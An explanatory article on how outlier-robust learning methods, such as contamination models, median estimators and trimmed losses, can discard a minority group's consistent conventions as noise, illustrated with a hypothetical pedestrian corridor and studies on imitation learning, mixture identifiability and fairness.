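# How robust learning methods discard minority conventions as noise or outliers

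## Slips, mistakes and conventions in demonstrated behavior

Robust learning methods train a statistical model on data that may be partly wrong by giving less influence, or none, to the data points that fit worst with the rest. Engineers use them when the data come from people, such as recordings of how pedestrians walk or how volunteers steer a robot arm, or judgments about which of two answers is better. A data point may fit badly because someone stumbled, or because that person belongs to a smaller group that consistently does the thing differently and is satisfied with doing so. A method that uses only fit treats both cases the same way, so the model may not learn the smaller group's way of acting.

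### Learning from what people do

In learning from demonstrations, a system learns the desired behavior from recorded examples of people acting, instead of from written rules. The simplest method, imitation learning, works out which action people take in each situation and copies it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that the behavior pursues, which is a number that scores how good an outcome is for the person acting. An inferred reward can guide a system in situations that nobody demonstrated. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give Google Maps as the largest published use. It used 110 million trips to model how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and route quality improved by 16 to 24%.

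In a hypothetical corridor, 100 people each meet a member of their own group coming straight at them, and a camera records whether each steps to their own right or left. Eighty-eight belong to group A, which keeps right, and 12 belong to group B, which keeps left. Three people accidentally step to the side they normally would not.

| | Passed right | Passed left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 86 | 2 (slips) | 88 |
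| Group B | 1 (slip) | 11 | 12 |
| Pooled data | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The camera does not record groups, so the learner gets only the bottom row. Two of the three slips are among the 13 people who passed left, and the third is among the 87 who passed right.

To get from such a record to a reward, a learner needs an assumption about how rewards produce actions. The usual one is the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule, under which better actions are more probable but worse ones still happen. For the corridor:

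P(right) = exp(R/T) / [exp(R/T) + exp(L/T)]

R and L are the rewards for passing right and left, and T is the temperature, which sets how random the choices are. Where actions have later consequences, the action's total expected value replaces the reward. As T approaches zero, the person always takes the better action, and as T grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) describes how an observer can use this rule to infer rewards from actions. For each candidate reward, the observer multiplies the probabilities of all the observed actions, then favors the rewards that make the whole record likely.

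Fitting this rule to the pooled corridor data gives (R − L)/T = ln(87/13), or about 1.9. Right looks clearly better, and the 13 people who passed on the left look as if they chose badly at a moderate temperature. The data determine only the ratio, because a small difference in reward at a low temperature fits exactly as well as a large difference at a high one. Fitting the rule to each group separately gives about 3.8 for group A and about −2.4 for group B. The single reward fitted to the pooled data therefore ranks the two sides wrongly for all twelve members of B, including the one who slipped.

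The temperature can be interpreted in different ways, and Rawat and Rust draw a distinction that matters for group B. In econometric models, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because they respond to things the analyst cannot see. In inverse reinforcement learning, the randomness usually enters as a direct preference for varied behavior. On the econometric reading, most of the left-passers are not noisy, because they are responding to whom they are meeting, which the camera does not record.

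Robots already learn side choices in this way. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues trained a model on recorded pedestrians with a feature for passing left or right, partly so that it could learn cultural preferences for one side. Their robotic wheelchair then followed the most likely joint path for itself and the people nearby. Given the corridor's data, and nothing else to distinguish the encounters, such a robot would always keep right, and the 13% minority would disappear from its behavior without any outlier removal. Sampling from the learned distribution would have kept the mixture, but it was too slow to run while driving, and a robot that picks left at random 13% of the time is little help to group B anyway. Replanning helps more. The robot could update its plan five times a second, and when one pedestrian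 insisted on the side it had not predicted, it changed course and gave way.

Real pedestrians do not divide as neatly into two groups as those in the invented corridor, so a real minority convention may be harder to detect. In the circle-crossing experiments of *Go left or right?* (2019), 68.75% of the samples went round on the right, and one participant went left in every experiment they attended. Most people favored one side, but the data did not fit a population split into strict right-keepers and strict left-keepers. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), between 17 and 20 of 32 walkers turned left before an obstacle, a weak majority that may be partly due to Japan's left-side driving.

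### Why designers want to discard data

Some demonstrations are simply bad. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) asked five people at a retirement facility, including four aged 79 to 86, to teach a robot arm to open a microwave using a handheld controller or a virtual-reality headset. People new to such equipment produce unintended jerks, oscillations, long pauses and repeated attempts. Even a small share of these recordings can do disproportionate damage when engineers use them to adjust a robot that already works. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) cites similar problems in large collections, including inconsistent novice recordings in RoboTurk, a crowd-sourced data set, and poor trajectories that remain among the 60,000 in BridgeData V2.

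Removing such data helps, and any objection to outlier removal has to account for the gains. Sojib and colleagues scored each recording by the power of its motion signal, which rises with erratic movement, and discarded the worst-scoring half. On a simulated task of moving a can, where each recording already had a quality label from 1 to 3, the remaining recordings had an average label of 2.53, compared with 1.99 after random deletion and 2.67 after deletion using the labels themselves. In *Learning from the Best* (2026), a robot trained on the 50 smoothest of 300 recordings of a hard two-armed task did 16% better than one trained on all of them.

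Outlier-robust methods limit the influence of data points that fit poorly. Many rest on a contamination model, which assumes that a share of the data comes from an arbitrary source and should be ignored. Some use a trimmed loss, which drops the examples the current model fits worst. These methods often also assume that most of the data is good. Sojib and colleagues note this assumption in three earlier methods for robot data, BCND, BED and SCIZOR, and object that lay users may not supply a good majority. Group B's complaint is different, because in the corridor the majority's demonstrations are good and so are nearly all of the minority's.

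Their own smoothness score does not depend on what the majority does. A person who keeps left with an even stride would score as well as one who keeps right, so a filter based on this score would not discard group B's behavior. How likely a filter is to discard a minority's behavior depends on what it measures, and similarity to other people is only one possible measure.

### What counts as an error

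An outlier is a data point that fits poorly with a model of the rest of the data, whatever the reason. Which points are outliers depends on the model. Passing on the right is the most common behavior in the corridor, so the people who passed on the left are outliers relative to the pooled data. Relative to group B's data alone, the outlier is the person who passed on the right.

A slip is an occasional departure from what the person normally does or intends. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors by intention. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If they went as planned but the plan was inadequate, the error is a mistake. The standard is the person's own plan, so the member of B who passed right slipped, even though 87 people did the same thing.

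Slips are also less random than the softmax rule suggests. Reason attributes about 40% of absent-minded slips to strong habits, which lead people to carry out a well-practiced routine in the wrong situation. He cites a Welsh bus driver who in 1982 took a double-decker under a low bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, killing six people. The driver was competently following his usual routine. A slip like this can look as purposeful as a convention.

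A systematic mistake is a stable way of acting that fails to meet the person's own aims or harms others. Reason's example is a technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster in London. He had a habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them. He had been trained wrongly, or had trained himself wrongly, and repetition made his work consistent but not correct. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that people often take such mistakes for deliberate rule-breaking.

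A convention is a stable way of acting shared by a group, where another way would have served as well. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account is arguably still the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people gain by matching their actions and there is more than one way to match. Some groups greet by shaking hands and others by bowing, and either works once everyone does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition. A regularity in how a population acts in a recurring situation is a convention if it is true, and common knowledge in that population, that:

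1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. everyone would prefer that all conform to some other, incompatible regularity, provided that at least all but one conformed to that.

Keeping left in group B meets these conditions apart from one slip, and Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions. In *A Mathematical Model for the Behavior of Pedestrians*, two walkers who each go right with probability p avoid each other with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is one half for people without a habit. Their habits raise this to 85% within group B and 96% within group A. When a member of A meets a member of B, the probability is about 10% before either adjusts. Keeping left works well only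 among people who keep left, so a robot in a mixed corridor would need to know which group it was facing.

Lewis's definition also doesn't specify how to choose the population, and the learner doesn't know how to choose it either. If the population is B, the convention is keeping left, but if it is all 100 people, the record looks like a convention of keeping right with 13 exceptions, provided 13 in 100 still counts as occasional. The expectations in the second clause would resolve this, because members of B expect one another to go left, but a camera does not record expectations. Asking people might not supply all the missing information either. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected to Lewis that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists.

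Some people act differently because they have a different goal, such as a walker who crosses to the left to read a noticeboard. A driver who always speeds is harder to classify. The speeding is too regular to be a slip, and it may serve the driver's aim of arriving early. HSE would class it as a violation, a deliberate departure from a rule. Under the definition above, it is still a systematic mistake because it endangers others. That classification depends on a judgment about harm, which no measure of fit can provide. If most drivers on a road speed, the careful driver would fit the data worst and be the outlier.

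Consistency within a group is evidence against slips, but a shared mistake can be as consistent as a convention. Twelve technicians trained by one bad instructor would agree with one another, differ from everybody else and do the same thing each time, just as group B does. To tell a convention from a shared mistake, someone has to check what the action does, for example whether trains run safely with the old wires left in, or whether two people who both keep left get past each other.

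The definitions do not cover everyone. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) describes a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and travels backwards in his wheelchair, pushing with his feet and craning his neck to see. He moves faster than most pedestrians, and his path can look erratic. Passers-by sometimes seize the chair at a crossing, turn it round and push him back onto the sidewalk. Adam's way of moving is neither a slip nor a mistake, because it is stable and gets him across the road, which is an ordinary goal. It is not a convention either, because he shares it with no group and another way would not have served him as well. It is an individual solution suited to his body, and a filter can discard it as easily as it discards a convention. Even the smoothness score that spares group B could rate Adam poorly if applied to paths along a street.

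Treviranus complains that data cleaning mostly treats this sort of difference as something to eliminate. The American disability-rights organization DREDF describes a possible result. A researcher showed a driving model images of a friend who moves backwards in her wheelchair. The system failed to recognize her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should proceed, which would have meant hitting her. One anecdote cannot show how common such failures are, or that data cleaning caused this one.

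### Two meanings of "robust"

Group fairness requires that a system not work much worse for one group of people than for another on some stated measure, such as error rate. In the corridor example, a model that always predicts "right" is correct for 87 of 100 people, including 86 of the 88 in group A but only 1 of the 12 in group B.

Researchers use "robust" for two kinds of method that would respond to those figures in opposite ways. An outlier-robust method limits the influence of the 13 people who fit poorly, which moves the model closer to "always right". A worst-group method aims to perform well on the group that the model serves worst, so it would start from the 1 in 12 and give group B more influence, if it had a way to identify that group.

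## Why pooled data cannot separate a minority convention from contamination

The contamination model behind many outlier-robust methods goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, who introduced it in 1964. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, write it as

P = (1 − e)X + eN

P is the distribution of the data, X is the sound distribution that the analyst wants to learn, N is a noise distribution, and e is the share of contamination. The analyst assumes something about X, for example that it is a bell curve, but nothing about N. The theory covers the worst case, in which an adversary picks N to do as much damage as possible, so any guarantee holds whatever N is.

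The corridor fits this formula exactly. If X is the behavior of group A, N is the behavior of group B, and e is 0.12, the formula gives 0.88 × 86/88 + 0.12 × 1/12 = 0.87, the share of people who passed right. A sound population with 12% contamination has the same mathematical form as a population with two conventions, and the analyst decides which part to call X and which to call N.

Under the model, there is a limit to what anyone can learn even about the majority. Suppose an analyst knows only that 87% of people passed right and that 13% of the records are contaminated. If all the contaminated records show people passing right, the sound people pass right about 85% of the time. If they all show people passing left, the sound people always pass right. Any rate in between also fits the data, and filming more people does not narrow the range. Diakonikolas and Kane prove this generally for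 bell curves by taking two curves whose means differ by an amount proportional to e and letting the adversary add different noise to each until the two mixtures are identical. For this reason *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, describes the model as quite pessimistic.

### Why the median and the trimmed mean need a sound majority

Estimators differ in how much of the sample must be uncontaminated, which statisticians measure with the breakdown point. The online statistics text *Robust estimators* describes it as the largest fraction of the sample that someone can change without being able to move the estimate arbitrarily far.

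Suppose the corridor camera also measured how far people stepped aside, and that 87 of the 100 moved 40 cm to the right and 13 moved 40 cm to the left. The mean is then 29.6 cm to the right, a position nobody took. A single recording fault that turned 40 cm into 40 km would shift the mean by about 400 m, and a larger error would shift it further, so its breakdown point is zero. The median, which is the middle value when the positions are ordered from left to right, is 40 cm to the right. Changing 13 or even 30 records to absurd values cannot push it outside the range of the sound ones, because more than half of the records are still sound. Once half or more are bad, they can move the median any distance.

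The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of points at each end and averages the rest. Dropping ten people from each end leaves 77 who went right and 3 who went left, for an average of 37 cm. Dropping 20 from each end gives 40 cm, and group B has no effect on the result. The trimmed mean withstands only as much contamination on one side as it cuts from that side, and it must cut less than half from each. No estimator that shifts by the same amount when all the data shift has a higher breakdown point than the median. Some estimators need more clean data than the median does, and *Robust Statistics, Part 1* (Rousseeuw, 2019) mentions one that needs three quarters of the observations to be clean.

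For a choice between two options, the median is a majority vote. If group B made up 88% of the people in the corridor, the same procedures would return "left" and discard group A. They depend only on the relative sizes of the groups, as do the imitation-learning methods that state their majority assumption explicitly.

### Two populations that produce the same record

With only one choice per person, no method can tell that the 13 left-passers are mostly not making errors.

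1. The learner sees one choice from each person and nothing else about them.
2. In a population with one convention, everybody means to keep right, and each person slips 13% of the time. A person picked at random passes left with probability 0.13.
3. In a population with two conventions, 88% of people belong to A and pass left 2 times in 88, and 12% belong to B and pass left 11 times in 12. A person picked at random passes left with probability 0.02 + 0.11 = 0.13.
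4. If the camera films people picked at random from a large population, every possible record is exactly as probable under one convention as under two.
5. A learning method turns a record into an output. If the records have the same probabilities, so do the outputs.

So no method that sees only these choices can tell the populations apart, even with footage of a million people. But the best output differs between them. If there is one convention, a robot should keep right for everyone, and discarding the 13% who pass on the left does no harm. If there are two, discarding them is wrong, because a robot that always keeps right walks into members of group B at 11 meetings out of 12, at least until somebody gives way.

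A 13% slip rate may seem implausible for such an easy task, and someone who knew from other studies that walkers slip about 2% of the time would have good reason to suspect a second group. But this knowledge comes from outside the record, so it does not affect the argument. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either, because one convention takes one number to describe and two groups take three. A learner with that preference would settle on one convention, and no amount of single-choice data could correct it.

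### What a second observation adds

Suppose the camera films each person twice, on different days. If there is one convention, everyone is equally likely to pass left by accident, so 0.13 × 0.13, or about 1.7% of people, pass left both times. If there are two conventions, most members of B pass left both times, and the share is 0.88 × (2/88)² + 0.12 × (11/12)², or about 10.1%.

| Expected share of people | One convention, 13% slips | Two conventions |
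|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 75.7% | 84.1% |
| Once each way | 22.6% | 5.7% |
| Left both times | 1.7% | 10.1% |

The difference shows up even in a small sample. If there were only one convention, the probability that ten or more of 100 people would pass left twice would be less than 1 in 100,000.

Two observations per person show that people differ in a stable way, but they do not determine how large the minority is. The figures in the right-hand column also fit a population in which 10% always pass left and the other 90% slip about 3.3% of the time, or one in which nearly 17% pass left 78% of the time and nobody else ever does. A third observation separates these cases. The share who pass left all three times is 9.2% in the corridor's two groups, 10.0% where the minority never slips and 7.9% where only the minority passes left. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability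 of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove that with m groups, 2m − 1 observations per person always suffice to recover the groups and their sizes, and that for every m there is some mixture for which 2m − 2 do not. Two groups therefore need three observations. This result holds only if the analyst knows how many groups to allow for, and real pedestrians, who mostly lean to one side without keeping strictly to it, may not form a small number of groups.

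The extra observation can come from a different person. Everyone in the corridor meets a member of their own group, so filming both walkers in an encounter gives the same 1.7% and 10.1%. This evidence is weaker, though, since one walker may go left only because the other already has.

Repeated observations also help outlier-robust methods, but the result is less welcome for group B. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) consider millions of people typing on their phones, each supplying a batch of k samples. Most batches come from roughly the same distribution, and a share e can be anything, including sabotage. With one sample per person, the unavoidable error is proportional to e. With k samples it falls to about e/√k, because a saboteur has to make a whole batch look believable. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with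 Person-Level Privacy* (2026) similarly explains that the difference between two distributions grows with the square root of the batch size, so an adversary must corrupt many more people to hide it.

In the corridor, the analyst who allowed for 13% contamination could only place the sound rate of passing right between 85% and 100%. Two observations per person narrow this to between 96.6% and 98.3%, which contains group A's actual rate of 97.7%. The method narrows the range by treating the consistent left-passers as contaminated people instead of contaminated choices. Qiao and Valiant allow sound sources to differ slightly from one another, but the two groups' rates of passing left differ by 89 percentage points.

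### Why repetition does not identify a mistake

Repeated observations separate slips from stable habits, but they cannot separate a systematic mistake from a convention, because both are stable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a human annotator's label for machine learning data into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and noise that varies from session to session. Asking the same annotator to label the item again reveals the session noise. How to interpret a stable difference between annotators depends on whether the task has a single truth for everyone or a truth for each annotator.

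Chew and colleagues give two examples with the same pattern of answers. In the first, annotators judge whether a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of fractures. One answers "true" twice, and the second, who lacks medical knowledge, answers "false" twice. In the other example, annotators judge whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and one says yes twice while the second says no twice. Chew and colleagues count the second annotator's answer as an error in the vitamin D example and as a valid reading in the other. They can do so because they know what kind of question each is.

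Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a stronger result. They assume that the learner already knows what a person would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing. The learner must then split this behavior into a reward and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into actions. Any reward fits the behavior, given a suitable planner. A member of B who always passes left may like the left and choose well, like the right and reliably choose the worse option, or go left by rote and care about neither. Favoring simple explanations does not remove the problem, since reversing both the reward and the planner gives an account of about the same complexity. To choose between these accounts, the learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply.

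In practice, few people would take seriously the idea that someone always picks what they like least. The ordinary assumption that people mostly do what suits them is enough to clear group B, but it would also clear the signal technician, whose habit of leaving old wires in place was dangerous.

When repetition cannot separate a minority convention from contamination, other information can help. Outcomes, such as whether trains run safely or walkers get past each other, are the most direct kind. For the many judgments that have no such outcome, researchers have turned to explanations. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) asked four annotators to label 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and to explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 explanations without seeing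 who had written them. Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. At least two of the other three annotators upheld 82.8% of the explanations.

The annotators gave 878 different labels across the 500 items. Dropping only the labels whose own annotators no longer stood by their explanations removed 129, while requiring peer approval removed 236. A peer vote therefore brings back some of the majority rule that the explanations were supposed to replace, so it can put minority labels at risk. Self-judgment can instead preserve errors, since a wrongly trained annotator would probably defend the wrong answer a month later.

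In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), annotators labeled posts as hateful or merely offensive and highlighted the words that justified the label. Pairs who chose different labels overlapped in their highlighting about as much as pairs who agreed (an average of 0.586 against 0.568, on a scale from 0 to 1), and some pairs who disagreed highlighted identical words. This is good evidence that careless reading did not cause the disagreements. The annotators may have had different thresholds for what counts as hateful, but one group may instead have misunderstood the instructions.

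### Do errors scatter while conventions cluster?

People who err usually make different mistakes, whereas people who share a convention do the same thing. The corridor hides this difference by offering only two choices. If the camera recorded whole paths, ten stumbling walkers would leave ten different tracks, and the members of B would leave one consistent line on the left. One recording of each person might then be enough to reveal group B. The argument from identical records is therefore strongest when each record contains very little information, such as a single judgment about which of two answers is better.

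Errors cluster too. Pew Research Center (2020) found that 4 to 7% of respondents in widely used online opt-in polls were bogus, and that they tended to pick positive answers rather than answer at random. About 78% of them approved of President Trump's job performance, and 84% approved of the 2010 health care law. Pew found that they inflated positive answers to a question about whether the country was going in the right direction, but hardly affected one about whether people trusted Democrats or Republicans more. A likely motive is the small reward for each survey, since anyone can sign up for as many as they like (Pew Research Center, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). On a single approval question, these respondents look like a small group with a firm opinion.

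Organized attacks are designed to produce clustered data. Qiao and Valiant give the example of "Google bombing", in which people linked a chosen phrase to a website. As a result, George W. Bush's biography was the top search result for "miserable failure" in September 2006.

Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, work out when clustering can find the real groups without adding false ones. They assume several real groups plus a share e of outliers that an adversary can place anywhere. If the outliers are clearly fewer than the smallest group, and the groups are far enough apart, an algorithm can return one estimate per group and no extras. If the outliers outnumber the smallest group, they can form false groups that look exactly like it. An algorithm that must find every real group then has to return at least k + e/w estimates,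 where k is the number of real groups and w is the smallest group's share of the data. The corridor has two groups, the smaller with 12% of the data, and 24% outliers. The algorithm would therefore have to return at least 2 + 0.24/0.12 = 4 estimates, two of them possibly fake.

The objection holds if the designer can set an upper limit on the rate of organized or shared errors and the minority is larger than that limit. If 4 to 7% of answers are bogus, a group of 12% would exceed the limit, but a group of 5% would not.

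Clustering can also make a minority easier to remove. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that in data with many measurements per record, outliers can shift the mean considerably even when none stands out individually. One remedy is to find a direction in which the data vary more than sound data should and remove points far out along it. A group that consistently does one thing differently creates such a direction, while errors in all directions partly cancel.

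### Returning several answers

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) drops the assumption that most of the data is sound. Only a share α of the data, which may be well below one half, comes from the distribution of interest, and the rest can be anything. No method can then return one reliable answer. If half the data is real and the other half is a copy of it shifted far to one side, nothing in the data shows which half is real. The paper therefore uses list-decodable learning, an idea from 2008, in which the algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. For some problems, the list has around 1/α answers, or about eight if α is 0.12.

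This suits group B better than the original contamination model does. The algorithm does not know which 12% of the data is real, so its guarantee has to hold for any sufficiently consistent group of that size. Charikar and colleagues point out that each group in a mixture can be treated in turn as the real data and everyone else as fake, so "keep right" and "keep left" would both be on the list.

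The list does not show which answer belongs to which group, and *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) notes that every entry but one could be arbitrarily wrong. Its method then runs a tournament to pick an entry about as good as the best, which makes sense when there is one true answer. The corridor has two, so picking one would drop a group again.

Greater accuracy requires a longer list. For bell-curve data, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, explain that earlier lists of about 1/α entries, where α is the sound share, had an error that grew as α shrank, and that no list of comparable size can avoid this. They show that an algorithm can reach any desired error with a list of roughly exp(log²(1/α)/error²) entries, up to a constant in the exponent. No algorithm can do substantially better. Halving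 the error quadruples the exponent, so describing a small group precisely can require a very long list.

Somebody then has to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues propose using a small set of verified data points, and they expect a number proportional to the logarithm of the list's length to be enough. The choice of those points decides the outcome, since points checked by members of group A would lead to "keep right". *A Data Prism* (2017) applies the idea to raters, of whom only a small share are reliable, and its method needs only a constant number of verified values however many items there are. But this setup assumes that each item has one correct value, so raters with a different convention count as unreliable.

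Data from each person served can instead determine which answer on the list to use. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (2022) considers devices that belong to several types of user, and describes using a few held-back samples from each device to choose the answer that fits it best. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) aims for methods that need less data from each source, since a typical user rates only a few movies. The corridor robot would need very little data per person. Given the two groups' habits, someone it has seen pass left once belongs to group B with probability 11/13, or 85%, and after two left passes the probability is 99.6%.

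## Trimmed losses and the examples they discard

Most systems that learn from people produce one model instead of a list of candidates, and designers often use a trimmed loss to protect that model from outliers. A loss measures how badly a model predicts an example. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest total loss over all the examples. Trimmed training drops a fixed share of the examples, chosen by the designer, and looks for the smallest total over the rest. The fitting process determines which examples are dropped.

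### Fit, rank, keep, refit

The oldest version is least trimmed squares, which *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Distributions via Iterative Trimming* (2020) traces to Rousseeuw in 1984. Ordinary least squares draws the line whose squared vertical distances to all the data points have the smallest sum. Least trimmed squares looks for a line and a set of, say, 90 points out of 100 that together give the smallest sum. The general objective is

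minimize, over θ and S, the sum of loss(θ, i) for all examples i in S

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and S can be any set that contains a share α of the examples.

An exact solution is hard to find, because nobody knows how well a model can fit a set of examples until they have fitted one to it. There are about 7 quadrillion ways to choose 87 of the 100 corridor records. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, use a shortcut instead:

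1. Fit the model to all the examples.
2. Compute each example's loss under the current model.
3. Keep the share α of examples with the lowest losses.
4. Refit the model to those examples only, and return to step 2.

Step 3 ranks the full data set every time, so an example discarded in one round can return in the next. Shen and Sanghavi (2019), in *Iterative Least Trimmed Squares for Mixed Linear Regression*, note that with squared losses each step lowers the total loss of the kept examples. The process therefore settles, though not always on the best available model.

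The shortcut suits neural networks because, early in training, their predictions tend to match correct labels more often than wrong ones. In one experiment, Shen and Sanghavi took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and mislabeled 40% of them, giving all the mislabeled images in a class the same wrong label. Ordinary training reached 62% accuracy, trimming reached 81%, and training on only the correct labels reached 90%. They had given the trimming algorithm a figure five percentage points below the true share of correct labels. Trimming too much can lower accuracy below that of ordinary training. On a small set of handwritten digits with 90% correct labels, ordinary training reached 92.4%, while trimming 15 percentage points more than the true error rate reached 90.6%.

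These gains come from removing consistent errors as well as random ones, and a minority convention is also consistent, so it can be removed too. In another experiment, Shen and Sanghavi trained an image generator on 80% handwritten digits and 20% pictures of clothing, treating the clothing as bad data. After five rounds the generator produced only digits. The clothing pictures counted as bad only because they were fewer and the designers did not want them.

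### What the guarantee covers

For linear models, Shen and Sanghavi prove that the procedure finds the right answer under these conditions:

- a large enough share of the examples follows one true rule, apart from random noise;
- the other examples may have arbitrary outputs, but their inputs are sound;
- the share the algorithm keeps is smaller than the share of sound examples;
- the inputs vary enough that any large subset still determines the rule;
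- the number of examples is at least proportional to d log d, where d is the number of input features.

Then, with high probability, each round satisfies

D(next) ≤ D(now)/2 + cσ

D is the distance between the fitted rule and the true one, σ is the size of the noise and c is a constant. Another term vanishes as the sample grows. The distance at least halves each round until the noise term dominates, and more data does not remove the error that remains.

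Group B breaks the first condition, because the corridor has two rules. A second theorem in the same paper covers data from several groups, each with its own linear rule. The algorithm converges toward one group's rule if it keeps a smaller share of the data than that group makes up, and if it starts close enough to that group's rule compared with the others. The other groups' data then count as the bad outputs. An algorithm that starts from a fit to all the data will usually start closest to the majority's rule.

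Shen and Sanghavi later used this behavior deliberately to recover every group's rule from mixed data. They run the loop from many starting points, keep a share of the records smaller than the smallest group, and check each result before accepting it. In the corridor, suppose an analyst starts from a model that strongly favors the left and keeps only 12 records. The algorithm keeps 12 of the 13 left passes, refits to "always left" and stays there. If the analyst keeps 87 records from the same start, the first round keeps all 13 left passes and 74 right passes, so the refitted model estimates that 85% pass right. The second round then drops every left pass. The procedure can find group B only if the analyst allows for a group that small. It can still fail if the number of corrupted records equals the size of the smallest group, the same limit Dmitriev and colleagues found for clustering.

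### Trimming the corridor data

The usual loss for a model that predicts probabilities is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what the person actually did. A model fitted to all 100 records assigns "right" a probability of 0.87, so each right pass has a loss of −ln(0.87), or 0.14, and each left pass a loss of −ln(0.13), or 2.04.

| Records trimmed | Conventional choices removed | Slips removed | Share passing right after refitting |
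|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 87% |
| 3 | 2.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 90% |
| 13 | 11 | 2 | 100% |

Trimming 13% of the records removes every left pass, though only two of those were slips. The only group B record that remains is its slip, a pass to the right, which the algorithm keeps as clean because it matches what group A does. The refitted model gives passing left a probability of zero. Under the softmax rule, the inferred preference for the right, (R − L)/T, rises from 1.9 to infinity.

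A careful designer who knew that people slip 3% of the time would trim only 3% of the records. The 13 left passes all have the same loss, so the algorithm must pick three arbitrarily. On average it removes 2.5 conventional choices and 0.5 slips, and 58% of the time it removes no slips. It can never remove all three slips, because group B's slip has the lowest loss. Further rounds do not help, since the same 13 records still fit worst after refitting. Knowing the correct error rate limits the damage to group B but does not help the algorithm find the errors.

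Shen and Sanghavi suggest choosing the share to keep by testing on held-out data, but this may not reveal the problem either. In the corridor, the most likely prediction is "right" in every row of the table, so the model is correct for 87% of new people whether the designer trims nothing or 13%. A test that scored the predicted probabilities would show a difference, because the model trained with 13% trimmed gives zero probability to something that 13% of people do.

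The ranking depends on the information the model has. If the camera recorded groups and the model fitted each one separately, a left pass in group B would have a loss of 0.09. The three slips would have losses between 2.5 and 3.8, so trimming 3% would remove exactly those three.

### Does trimming widen the gap between groups?

Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, tested how trimming affects group fairness. They used COMPAS, which records whether 5,278 people in the US reoffended, and AdultCensus, which records the income levels of 43,131 people. In both, the groups were the two genders. They also generated synthetic data with an invented group variable.

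Their main measure is equalized odds disparity. Take everyone who had the same true outcome, such as everyone who did reoffend. Compare how often the model predicts reoffending for one gender with how often it does so for all of them together. The disparity is the largest such difference over both genders and both outcomes:

disparity = max over z and y of |P(prediction = 1 | group z, outcome y) − P(prediction = 1 | outcome y)|

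A value of zero means that people with the same outcome receive the same predictions on average, whichever group they belong to.

Roh and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and tested the models on correct labels. In one version they chose the flips that lowered accuracy most. In the other they flipped labels only in the group where doing so lowered overall accuracy most. They gave the trimming algorithm the true share of correct labels.

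| Data | Labels flipped | Disparity without trimming | Disparity with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | any group | .123 | .145 |
| COMPAS | one group | .668 | .573 |
| Synthetic | any group | .557 | .424 |
| Synthetic | one group | .405 | .315 |
| AdultCensus | any group | .070 | .087 |
| AdultCensus | one group | .095 | .144 |

Trimming raised the disparity in three comparisons and lowered it in three. The COMPAS result in the first row best fits the worry, because accuracy rose from .503 to .536 while the disparity grew. But the evidence is weak. The .022 increase in disparity is about as large as the reported spread of the untrimmed result over five runs (±.021), and both models were barely more accurate than a coin toss. The first AdultCensus increase is also within the reported spread, and the second is about twice the spread. On the synthetic data, trimming raised accuracy (from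 .665 to .716 in the first version) and lowered the disparity.

To explain the increase, Roh and colleagues split COMPAS into four sets by gender and outcome. The smallest set had the highest loss at every stage of training, so trimming would remove its members most often. They don't explain the decreases, but a change to the corridor example suggests how these could happen. Suppose everyone in group B keeps right except one person who slips, and a faulty camera records the group in mirror image. The record is then the same as before, with 11 members of B passing left and one passing right. Trimming 13% again produces "always right", but this rule now suits 11 of the group's 12 members. Whether trimming helps or harms a group depends on whether most of its badly fitting records are false or true.

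That may be why disparity fell on COMPAS when the flips targeted one group, since the false labels were concentrated there. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of flipping on AdultCensus made trimming more harmful. Perhaps so many of a group's labels were wrong that the model learned those, and the correct labels then fitted worst.

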